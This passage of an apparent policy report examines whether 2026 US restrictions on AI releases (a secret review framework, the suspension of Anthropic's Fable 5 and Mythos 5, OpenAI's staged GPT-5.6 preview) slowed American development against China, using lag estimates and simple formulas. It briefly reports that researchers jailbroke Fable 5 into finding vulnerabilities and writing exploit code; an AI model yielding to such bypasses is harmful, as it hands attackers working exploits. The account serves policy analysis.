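Large companies have seen the text of the review framework, but the White House mostly left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the document on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on the secrecy, and Democrats were pressing the White House for answers in October.

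On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

The government had to list what it was withholding, and that list is the best public evidence that the process is in use. It includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework, and the earliest message came a day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. The list describes the partners as derived from confidential customer lists, so companies apparently proposed their own customers and officials approved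 them. It does not name the models or show how long any of them waited, so it can't be used to measure the effect on release dates.

### The argument from the race with China

Sacks said on Fox Business on 8 June that America could lose the race to China if Washington built "an FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he says that "every month counts" because the American lead is only six to nine months.

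The argument depends on two assumptions, that each day of review delays a release by a day and that each day of delay shortens the national lead by a day. If both are true, a 90-day review would use up a third to a half of the lead that Sacks describes.

Sacks himself rejects the first assumption for short reviews. On the day of the signing, he called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because it would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases". This is plausible because a developer spends weeks testing and preparing a model before any outsider gets it, and the government can review it during those weeks. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the limited release in April. A 30-day review could have fitted inside that period, but a 90-day review starting the same day would have delayed the release by 48 days.

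| Length of review | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead | Delay to Mythos Preview's limited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 5% | None |
| 30 days | 16% | 11% | None |
| 90 days | 49% | 33% | 48 days |

The shares are a worst case in which every day of review shortens the lead by a day. The last column is calculated as if the review started with internal use and Anthropic would otherwise have kept to its dates. Companies that normally release a model sooner after finishing it would lose more time.

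The second assumption is weaker, and it determines whether the delay grows with each new model. Suppose a developer finishes a model every two months and the government holds each one for 30 days. Customers get the sixth model 30 days late, just like the first, because the developer keeps working on later models during each review. If the developer could not start a new model until the last one had passed review, six reviews would add 180 days, which is about the whole of a six-month lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention the "compounding cost of slowing American AI development" as a sincere reason to oppose the order. The delay would compound only if developers had to wait for each review to end before starting the next model, and the order does not require that.

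A long review could still cause growing delays if the testers fell behind. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed to a recent period when companies released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model were reviewed for 90 days, the government would be reviewing six models at any time. With 30-day reviews, it would be reviewing two. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the resources for 90-day reviews. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* adds that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, so a developer might have a replacement ready before it could sell the original. A review that long could cut revenue badly even if research continued at full speed.

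### Alexander's estimate of the cost of safety rules

In November 2025, before Mythos or the order existed, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of safety rules. His Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* covers bills in California and New York and a federal proposal by Dean Ball. These would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the models could.

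Alexander first estimates the cost of testing. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work, at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company, which pays higher salaries, and compares this with $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6. On these figures, testing adds at most 0.1 percent to the cost of training. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be "complexity, personnel, and delay" and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. He allows perhaps another 1 percent for rules that campaigners might ask for next.

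He estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he considers worth one to two years. Losing 2 percent would reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. His figures can be turned into days if each equal multiple of computing power is worth the same amount of time. For a lead of L days and a share c of computing power lost to regulation,

time lost = L × log(1 / (1 − c)) / log(10)

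With c at 0.01 the loss is about two to three days, and with c at 0.02 it is three to six. Both are much shorter than Sacks's figure of months, but the two men measure different things. Alexander counts costs in money and staff, which reduce the size of a training run. He accounts for delay only in the informal guess that raised his figure to 1 percent. None of the bills he discusses makes a company wait for a government review before releasing a model, so his 1 percent can't be used to show that such a review would slow development only slightly.

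By the same formula, a complete 30-day halt in development would set the US back as much as losing 9 to 17 percent of its computing power, far more than Alexander's estimate. If research continues during the review, the setback could be close to zero.

Alexander also compares safety rules with chip exports. He cites calculations by the think tank IFP that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage to about two times. On his scale, a fall from ten times to two would shorten the US lead by roughly 8 to 17 months. He accuses Sacks of helping to dismantle export controls while opposing safety rules in the name of the race. The challenge to Sacks's consistency is fair, but Sacks could still be right about a 90-day review even if he is wrong about chips.

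### Whether a review delays training

The order doesn't require developers to stop training or using a model internally, so a review restricts release without pausing development. During the 30 days, the company can improve the model under review, though large changes might require another test.

Besides reducing sales, a review takes staff time, which could slow training indirectly because the people best able to answer reviewers' questions are often building the next model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* predicts that participating companies will face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

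The formula from the first section, delay = s × R, roughly estimates how long review would delay the next model. Here s is the share of progress that depends on having the newest model on sale, and R is the number of days that review adds to the developer's own preparation. For a model on Mythos Preview's timetable, a 30-day review adds no days and a 90-day review adds 48. If s is 0.1, a made-up value, the 90-day review delays the next model by about five days. Staff time spent on the review would add to that delay.

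Sacks and Alexander both leave out the risk of a leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. A Chinese developer that stole a model or its training methods from the government might gain more than from a month's delay to an American release. The order requires protections for confidentiality and against insider threats, but the public cannot judge them while the framework is secret. Alexander does point out, however, that safety laws requiring companies to protect their unreleased models also make those models harder for China to steal.

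Delaying a release would slow the use of AI more directly than its development. Alexander divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and thinks China's best chance is in applications, where it could put slightly weaker AI to work in factories and drones sooner than America does. He argues that safety rules hardly affect applications, but he has in mind rules that don't delay releases. A review that did delay a release would hold up every American business waiting to build on the model, even if training never slowed, though the trusted partners would wait less than the others. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that review might instead speed adoption, because large companies may hesitate to use new models while they are unsure of the security risks.

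## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the staged release of GPT-5.6

Two restrictions followed the executive order in June 2026: the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both were short, had clear dates and did not restrict training. They come close to natural experiments, which are events that nobody arranged for research but that change one condition sharply enough to allow a before-and-after comparison.

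### The directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the less guarded version, to a few Glasswing partners the same day. Anthropic received a government letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred every foreign national from using either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department issued the order under national-security export controls.

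Export controls mostly stop goods and technical data from leaving a country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives a foreign national inside the country access to controlled technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used these controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access to both models. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

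The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards, and use them for attacks.

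Anthropic's main objection was that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did so in Anthropic's tests. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the suspension did not keep attackers from finding anything the Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

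Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a finding that had led to the suspension of one of its products, and the government did not give its side in the letter. Anthropic's objection also addresses only part of the concern. A narrow bypass may give an attacker little, but Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. A bypass that removed most of the safeguards would therefore be serious. Nobody had found one by 30 June, but Anthropic thinks someone eventually will. An official could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still want to know how quickly the company could repair a worse failure.

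Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in statute, with technical evidence and clear rules. Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Rival countries influenced the form of the restriction more clearly than its timing. The restriction was an export control, a tool for keeping technology from foreigners, but it also cut off American customers, while Kimi K2.7 remained available.

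### The terms of restoration

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension began.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. By Anthropic's count, it stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful than before.

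The company made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would assign staff and computing power to joint research and government testing.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

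It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for the severity of jailbreaks, which officials did not have in June. The scale would rate each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do and how easily others can find the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion.

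These commitments could delay Anthropic's development more than the suspension did. In the month before Fable 5's launch, the company had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. Staff and chips used for government testing are also unavailable for research on the next model for as long as the commitments last. The size of the computing allocation is not public, so the delay could be trivial.

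Anthropic had commercial reasons to settle. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that potential buyers could worry about the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models.

### GPT-5.6 goes to twenty companies

Before GPT-5.6 went on sale, two White House offices, the ones for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit it to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. By this account, they based the request on a comparison with a competitor's model.

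The preview began on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that it included about 20 companies and that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI understood the procedure as sharing names with the government and receiving feedback.

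OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it could hardly have ignored that the government had forced its main competitor's best model offline two weeks earlier. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objects to making such a process the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limits as the surest route to a broad release within weeks.

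That release came on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hoped for in a staff memo. The preview itself can have delayed general release by at most 13 days, and the true delay may be shorter. Roytburg and Nolan report that people would test the model's safeguards for two more weeks before launch. If OpenAI had planned those tests anyway, the request may have delayed the release very little.

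If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, it would have had five days to sell it while Fable 5 was unavailable. The government's request removed that advantage. During those days the government was holding back the newest models of both companies, which probably eased the pressure between them a little but did not restrain Chinese developers.

Competition returned quickly once both models were on sale. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after 7 July and charge for it by usage. On 18 July it announced that its more expensive plans would keep the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits competition from GPT-5.6 for the change and wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back training to serve the extra demand. If so, the general release of GPT-5.6 diverted chips from Anthropic's research,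 and the restriction had delayed that by up to 13 days. Willison is speculating, but serving customers and doing research do compete for chips.

### Release dates before and after

The table below lists the two companies' releases in order. Anthropic's *Newsroom* lists the launch of Claude Sonnet 5 beside the announcement that Fable 5 was returning. The September date comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported them in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The revenue figures are growth rates up to mid-2026 from Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

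| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, limited | – | – |
| About 23 April | – | GPT-5.5 | – |
| Revenue growth to mid-2026 | About 10 times a year | 3 to 4 times a year | – |
| 9 June | Fable 5; Mythos 5, limited | – | – |
| 12 June | Both models suspended | – | – |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 back for some US organisations | GPT-5.6, about 20 companies | – |
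| About 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – |
| 1 July | Fable 5 back | – | – |
| 9 July | – | GPT-5.6, general release | – |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1; Mythos 5.1, limited | – | 166 (Fable 5.1) |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | Above 166 |
| By 23 October | – | GPT-6 Astra | Above 166 |

At first sight, the table suggests that each day of the suspension delayed Anthropic's next model by about a day. Anthropic took 63 days to go from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 and 84 days to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The second gap is 21 days longer, which is close to the length of the suspension.

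This is weak evidence. Two gaps are too few to establish a usual interval, and the first ended with a new generation of models while the second ended with an upgrade to that generation. Anthropic also launched Sonnet 5 around the end of the suspension. About four weeks after Fable 5.1, it had Opus 5.5, which scored higher, so measuring from Fable 5 to the next higher-scoring Opus model would give a different delay. The September release also included changes to the safeguards and new privacy protections, either of which could have determined its date.

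OpenAI's dates are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 reached its first partners 64 days after GPT-5.5 went on sale and everyone else after 77 days. GPT-6 Astra followed within another 106 days and shared first place on the index with Opus 5.5. Both companies stayed at the frontier, but a week's setback would not have changed that.

An effect would also be slow to appear in revenue. A company whose revenue grows tenfold in a year adds about 13 percent every 19 days, which could hide a modest loss of sales. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the directive arrived, so it had hardly begun to add to revenue. These facts fit FutureSearch's judgement that most of Anthropic's business was untouched, though Anthropic's total revenue can't show how much Fable 5 would have earned during the suspension.

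### Anthropic's pace doubled, by METR's estimate

Much better evidence about Anthropic's pace appeared in November. The testing nonprofit METR had placed a team in the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

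METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with clear answers, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

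The estimate depends on which models are included. Other reasonable analytical choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference might mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration would disappear.

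METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

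Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, so competition limited what the public could learn about the pace of the race. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but it warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

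Anthropic had given a slightly more cautious figure in the public version of an August document, where it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR saw a private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

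In mid-July, two weeks after Fable 5 came back, the company was plausibly developing models at twice its old pace. If so, the June suspension did not cause a lasting slowdown, though it might still have delayed development by several days.

Most of the acceleration would not have been visible from release dates alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Adding scores from recent internal models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

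### Google reported no speed-up of its own

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion, finding no significant acceleration in the company's progress even though AI was writing most of its production code. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

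Google and METR could both be right. The companies may use AI differently in research, and the assessments used different scales to measure progress. Google also assessed itself, while outsiders assessed Anthropic. The finding may also have quickly become outdated. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

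Google's trend is a poor guide to what Anthropic would have done without the suspension, even though neither of the June restrictions applied to Google. If restricting releases slowed development, one might expect Anthropic to have fallen behind its own trend while Google stayed on track. Anthropic instead reported a larger acceleration than Google. That acceleration began in 2025, before the suspension, so it isn't evidence that suspensions speed up research.

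### How a ban on staff differs from a ban on customers

Unlike the request to OpenAI, the directive against Anthropic covered the developer's own foreign employees, which bears directly on development. A developer that loses customers also loses revenue and feedback, but its researchers still have their tools and may even gain chips. If the researchers lose access to the model, their work slows immediately.

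How much development slows depends on how much developers rely on AI. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, notes that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. He still concludes that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

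Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to a larger figure for research labour. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given result. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve at more than twice the old rate, perhaps two to three times, to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, and labour must rise to between four and nine times its old level. She raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. She had not seen the redacted evidence and calls the figure very uncertain.

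The square-root rule gives a rough idea of what the staff ban could have cost. Let f be the share of research labour that lost the model and u the factor by which the model had raised those people's productivity above whatever they used instead. Over the 18 days that the controls lasted,

days of progress in methods lost = 18 × (1 − √(1 − f + f/u))

| Who loses access | What they use instead | Assumed u | Days lost |
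|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of researchers | The previous model | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| All researchers | The previous model | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 40% of researchers | No AI at all | 10 | 3.6 |
| All researchers | No AI at all | 10 | 12.3 |

The 40 percent and the factor of 1.2 are invented, and the calculation assumes that researchers' contributions simply add up. The first two rows are closer to what happened, because the directive named only two models and left the rest available. A foreign engineer could return to Opus 4.8, and presumably to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were also so new to the public that a model one generation older was still very strong. A ban on internal use of every recent model would slow research much more, and the effect would grow as research came to depend more on AI.

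Anthropic did not describe in either of its statements how its researchers worked during the suspension. It may have let American staff keep using the models, or withdrawn them from all staff as it did from all customers. The letter dealt with access to two finished models, so as Anthropic describes it, the letter did not require the company to stop training another.

### Why two short episodes cannot isolate the effect

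Anthropic did not stop all development during the 19 days, but even a complete stop would have had an effect too small for METR's method to detect. If Anthropic would otherwise have progressed at 1.9 times its old rate all year, the stop would have lowered the year's average to about 1.8, which is well within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Losing one or two days would have changed the average by about 0.01.

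The acceleration makes the suspension's effect even harder to measure, because a before-and-after comparison needs a steady trend. Anthropic's progress was already speeding up before June for reasons unrelated to the directive. In a comparison of autumn with spring, the faster pace would hide any loss, and the suspension might even appear to have helped. Correcting for this would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have sped up without the suspension, and METR's plausible values for its pace range from 1.3 to 3.

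The government also restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 because they were unusually capable, and whatever made them so capable may also help their companies improve faster than others. The two cases were not independent, because OpenAI could prepare for its preview after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI's older models while Fable 5 was unavailable.

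Internal records might narrow the range. METR's team saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute by type of training, and measures of how much AI was speeding up the work. Someone with the same access could look for a dip in experiments or merged code between 12 and 30 June, and check whether foreign staff slowed down more than American staff. The second comparison would be the most informative because both groups worked at the same company with the same chips on the same days, but it would work only if Anthropic let its American staff keep using the models.

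## Kimi K3 and the measured gap between American and Chinese models

On 16 July 2026, fifteen days after Fable 5 went back on sale, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat every American competitor on a popular coding test. The timing suggested that American restraint had helped China catch up. Whether 19 days of restraint could have done that depends on the size of the American lead, which estimates published in 2026 put at anywhere from weeks to nine months.

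### A Chinese model near the top

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot first offered it through its own website and programming interface, then published the weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computers. Within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had too few computers to serve them, according to Taboga (2026) in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

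The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the top version of GPT-5.6, scored higher. K3 ranked first for front-end code (the parts of a website that users see) on Arena, where people vote for the results they prefer. It scored 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Moonshot published its own results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

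Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. A week after K3's launch, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) restored some of that comfort by finding K3 well below the leading American models at building exploits and attacking a simulated network. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had suspended Fable 5 in June, presented the results as proof of American dominance in AI, but they covered only hacking and could not show which country led overall. The results were consistent with the case for the June restrictions, because attackers could not yet download a model with the hacking skills that had worried officials.

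American companies disagreed about how to respond to open-weight models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published on launch day, reported the argument that their chief executives would be unlikely to lobby Washington against such models unless they saw a serious competitive threat. But on 24 July a large group of technology companies, including most American AI labs, signed an open letter about the drawbacks of banning them.

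### How to count the months

Capability lag is simplest to calculate from release dates. If a follower releases a model with score S on date D, and T is the earliest date on which any leading company had released one scoring at least S, then

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Artificial Analysis described K3 as comparable to GPT-5.5, which went on sale around 23 April. If the two were exactly equal, K3's lag was 84 days, a little under three months.

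The formula measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's level, but not how much the leader has improved since. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models released since January trailed the closed frontier by four months, or 8 points on its capability index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large, if the leaders have just made a big jump. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now". If Anthropic was improving at twice its old rate, as METR estimated, four months of its progress in 2026 equaled about eight months at the earlier pace.

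CAISI (2026) used a more elaborate method when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, in April. The method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question from the same table of answers. Here the AI models are the pupils. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

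p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then draws a trend line through the best American models and compares the Chinese model with that line. DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5 from August 2025.

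On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points means triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI has published no overall lag for K3. Its newest overall result is for GLM-5.2, which it judged similar to GPT-5.2, a model from about six months earlier, in December 2025. Epoch AI's long-run comparison, which also predates K3, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from October, but it covers only hacking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute was more optimistic for China, writing after K3's release that the gap had closed to "a matter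 of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

| Source | Models behind the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
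| CAISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Fedasiuk, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Weeks |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 scored about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI put the same model eight months behind. On a university mathematics contest, both DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had fixed its set of tests in advance, so it did not choose them to make DeepSeek look bad.

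*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Questions from public tests can end up in training data, and developers can tune a model for tests they know about. Easy tests also make models look alike, because every good model scores near the maximum. The private results are probably the better guide to how models perform on new tasks, though they come from fewer tests.

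Comparisons also differ in whether they include models that American companies have not released. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the rankings of K3 left out Mythos. Months earlier, Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu AI (which trades as Z.ai), had said in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies keep so many models to themselves.

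Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model of that class, Fable 5. A lag measured by public release dates leaves out those three and a half months. A few days after K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic can't have built Opus 5 in that time, so the model must have been finished or nearly finished when K3 came out. Some commentators think American labs hold trained models in reserve for such moments, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

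Opus 5 also weakens the case that the June suspension delayed Anthropic. By this index, the company had a better public model than Fable 5 after roughly six weeks. The 84-day gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 looked long only because it left out Opus 5.

Cost matters too, since a model can often raise its score by producing more text before it answers. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable 5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used about 130 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, twice the median. Its average cost per task was $0.95, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than K3 and ran twice as fast. CAISI limits how many tokens a model may use on some tests, and a model that uses many tokens is likely to look further behind on those tests than on tests without limits.

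### Newer Chinese models

Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November. Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max outperformed both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Fable 5.1 dates from 1 September, so the claim would put Alibaba about eleven weeks behind on those tests. DeepSeek's self-reported scores had understated its lag by six months, which is a reason to wait for outside results. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly AI review by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Qwen4-Max costs about 60 percent less per task than its predecessor. It also lists Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which can interpret images, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among November's releases, so the leaders were also advancing.

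Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights private, so estimates that compare open models with closed ones will miss it. If other Chinese companies do the same, these estimates will become a worse substitute for a comparison between countries. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

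### Four restrictions set against the lead

Four months and eight months are reasonable low and high values for the American lead in 2026. The table compares them with four periods from the American cases: the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, the 19-day suspension of Fable 5, the executive order's 30-day review and the 90-day review in the order's first draft. In the first comparison, each day of restriction is assumed to delay American development by a full day, and in the second, by a tenth of a day.

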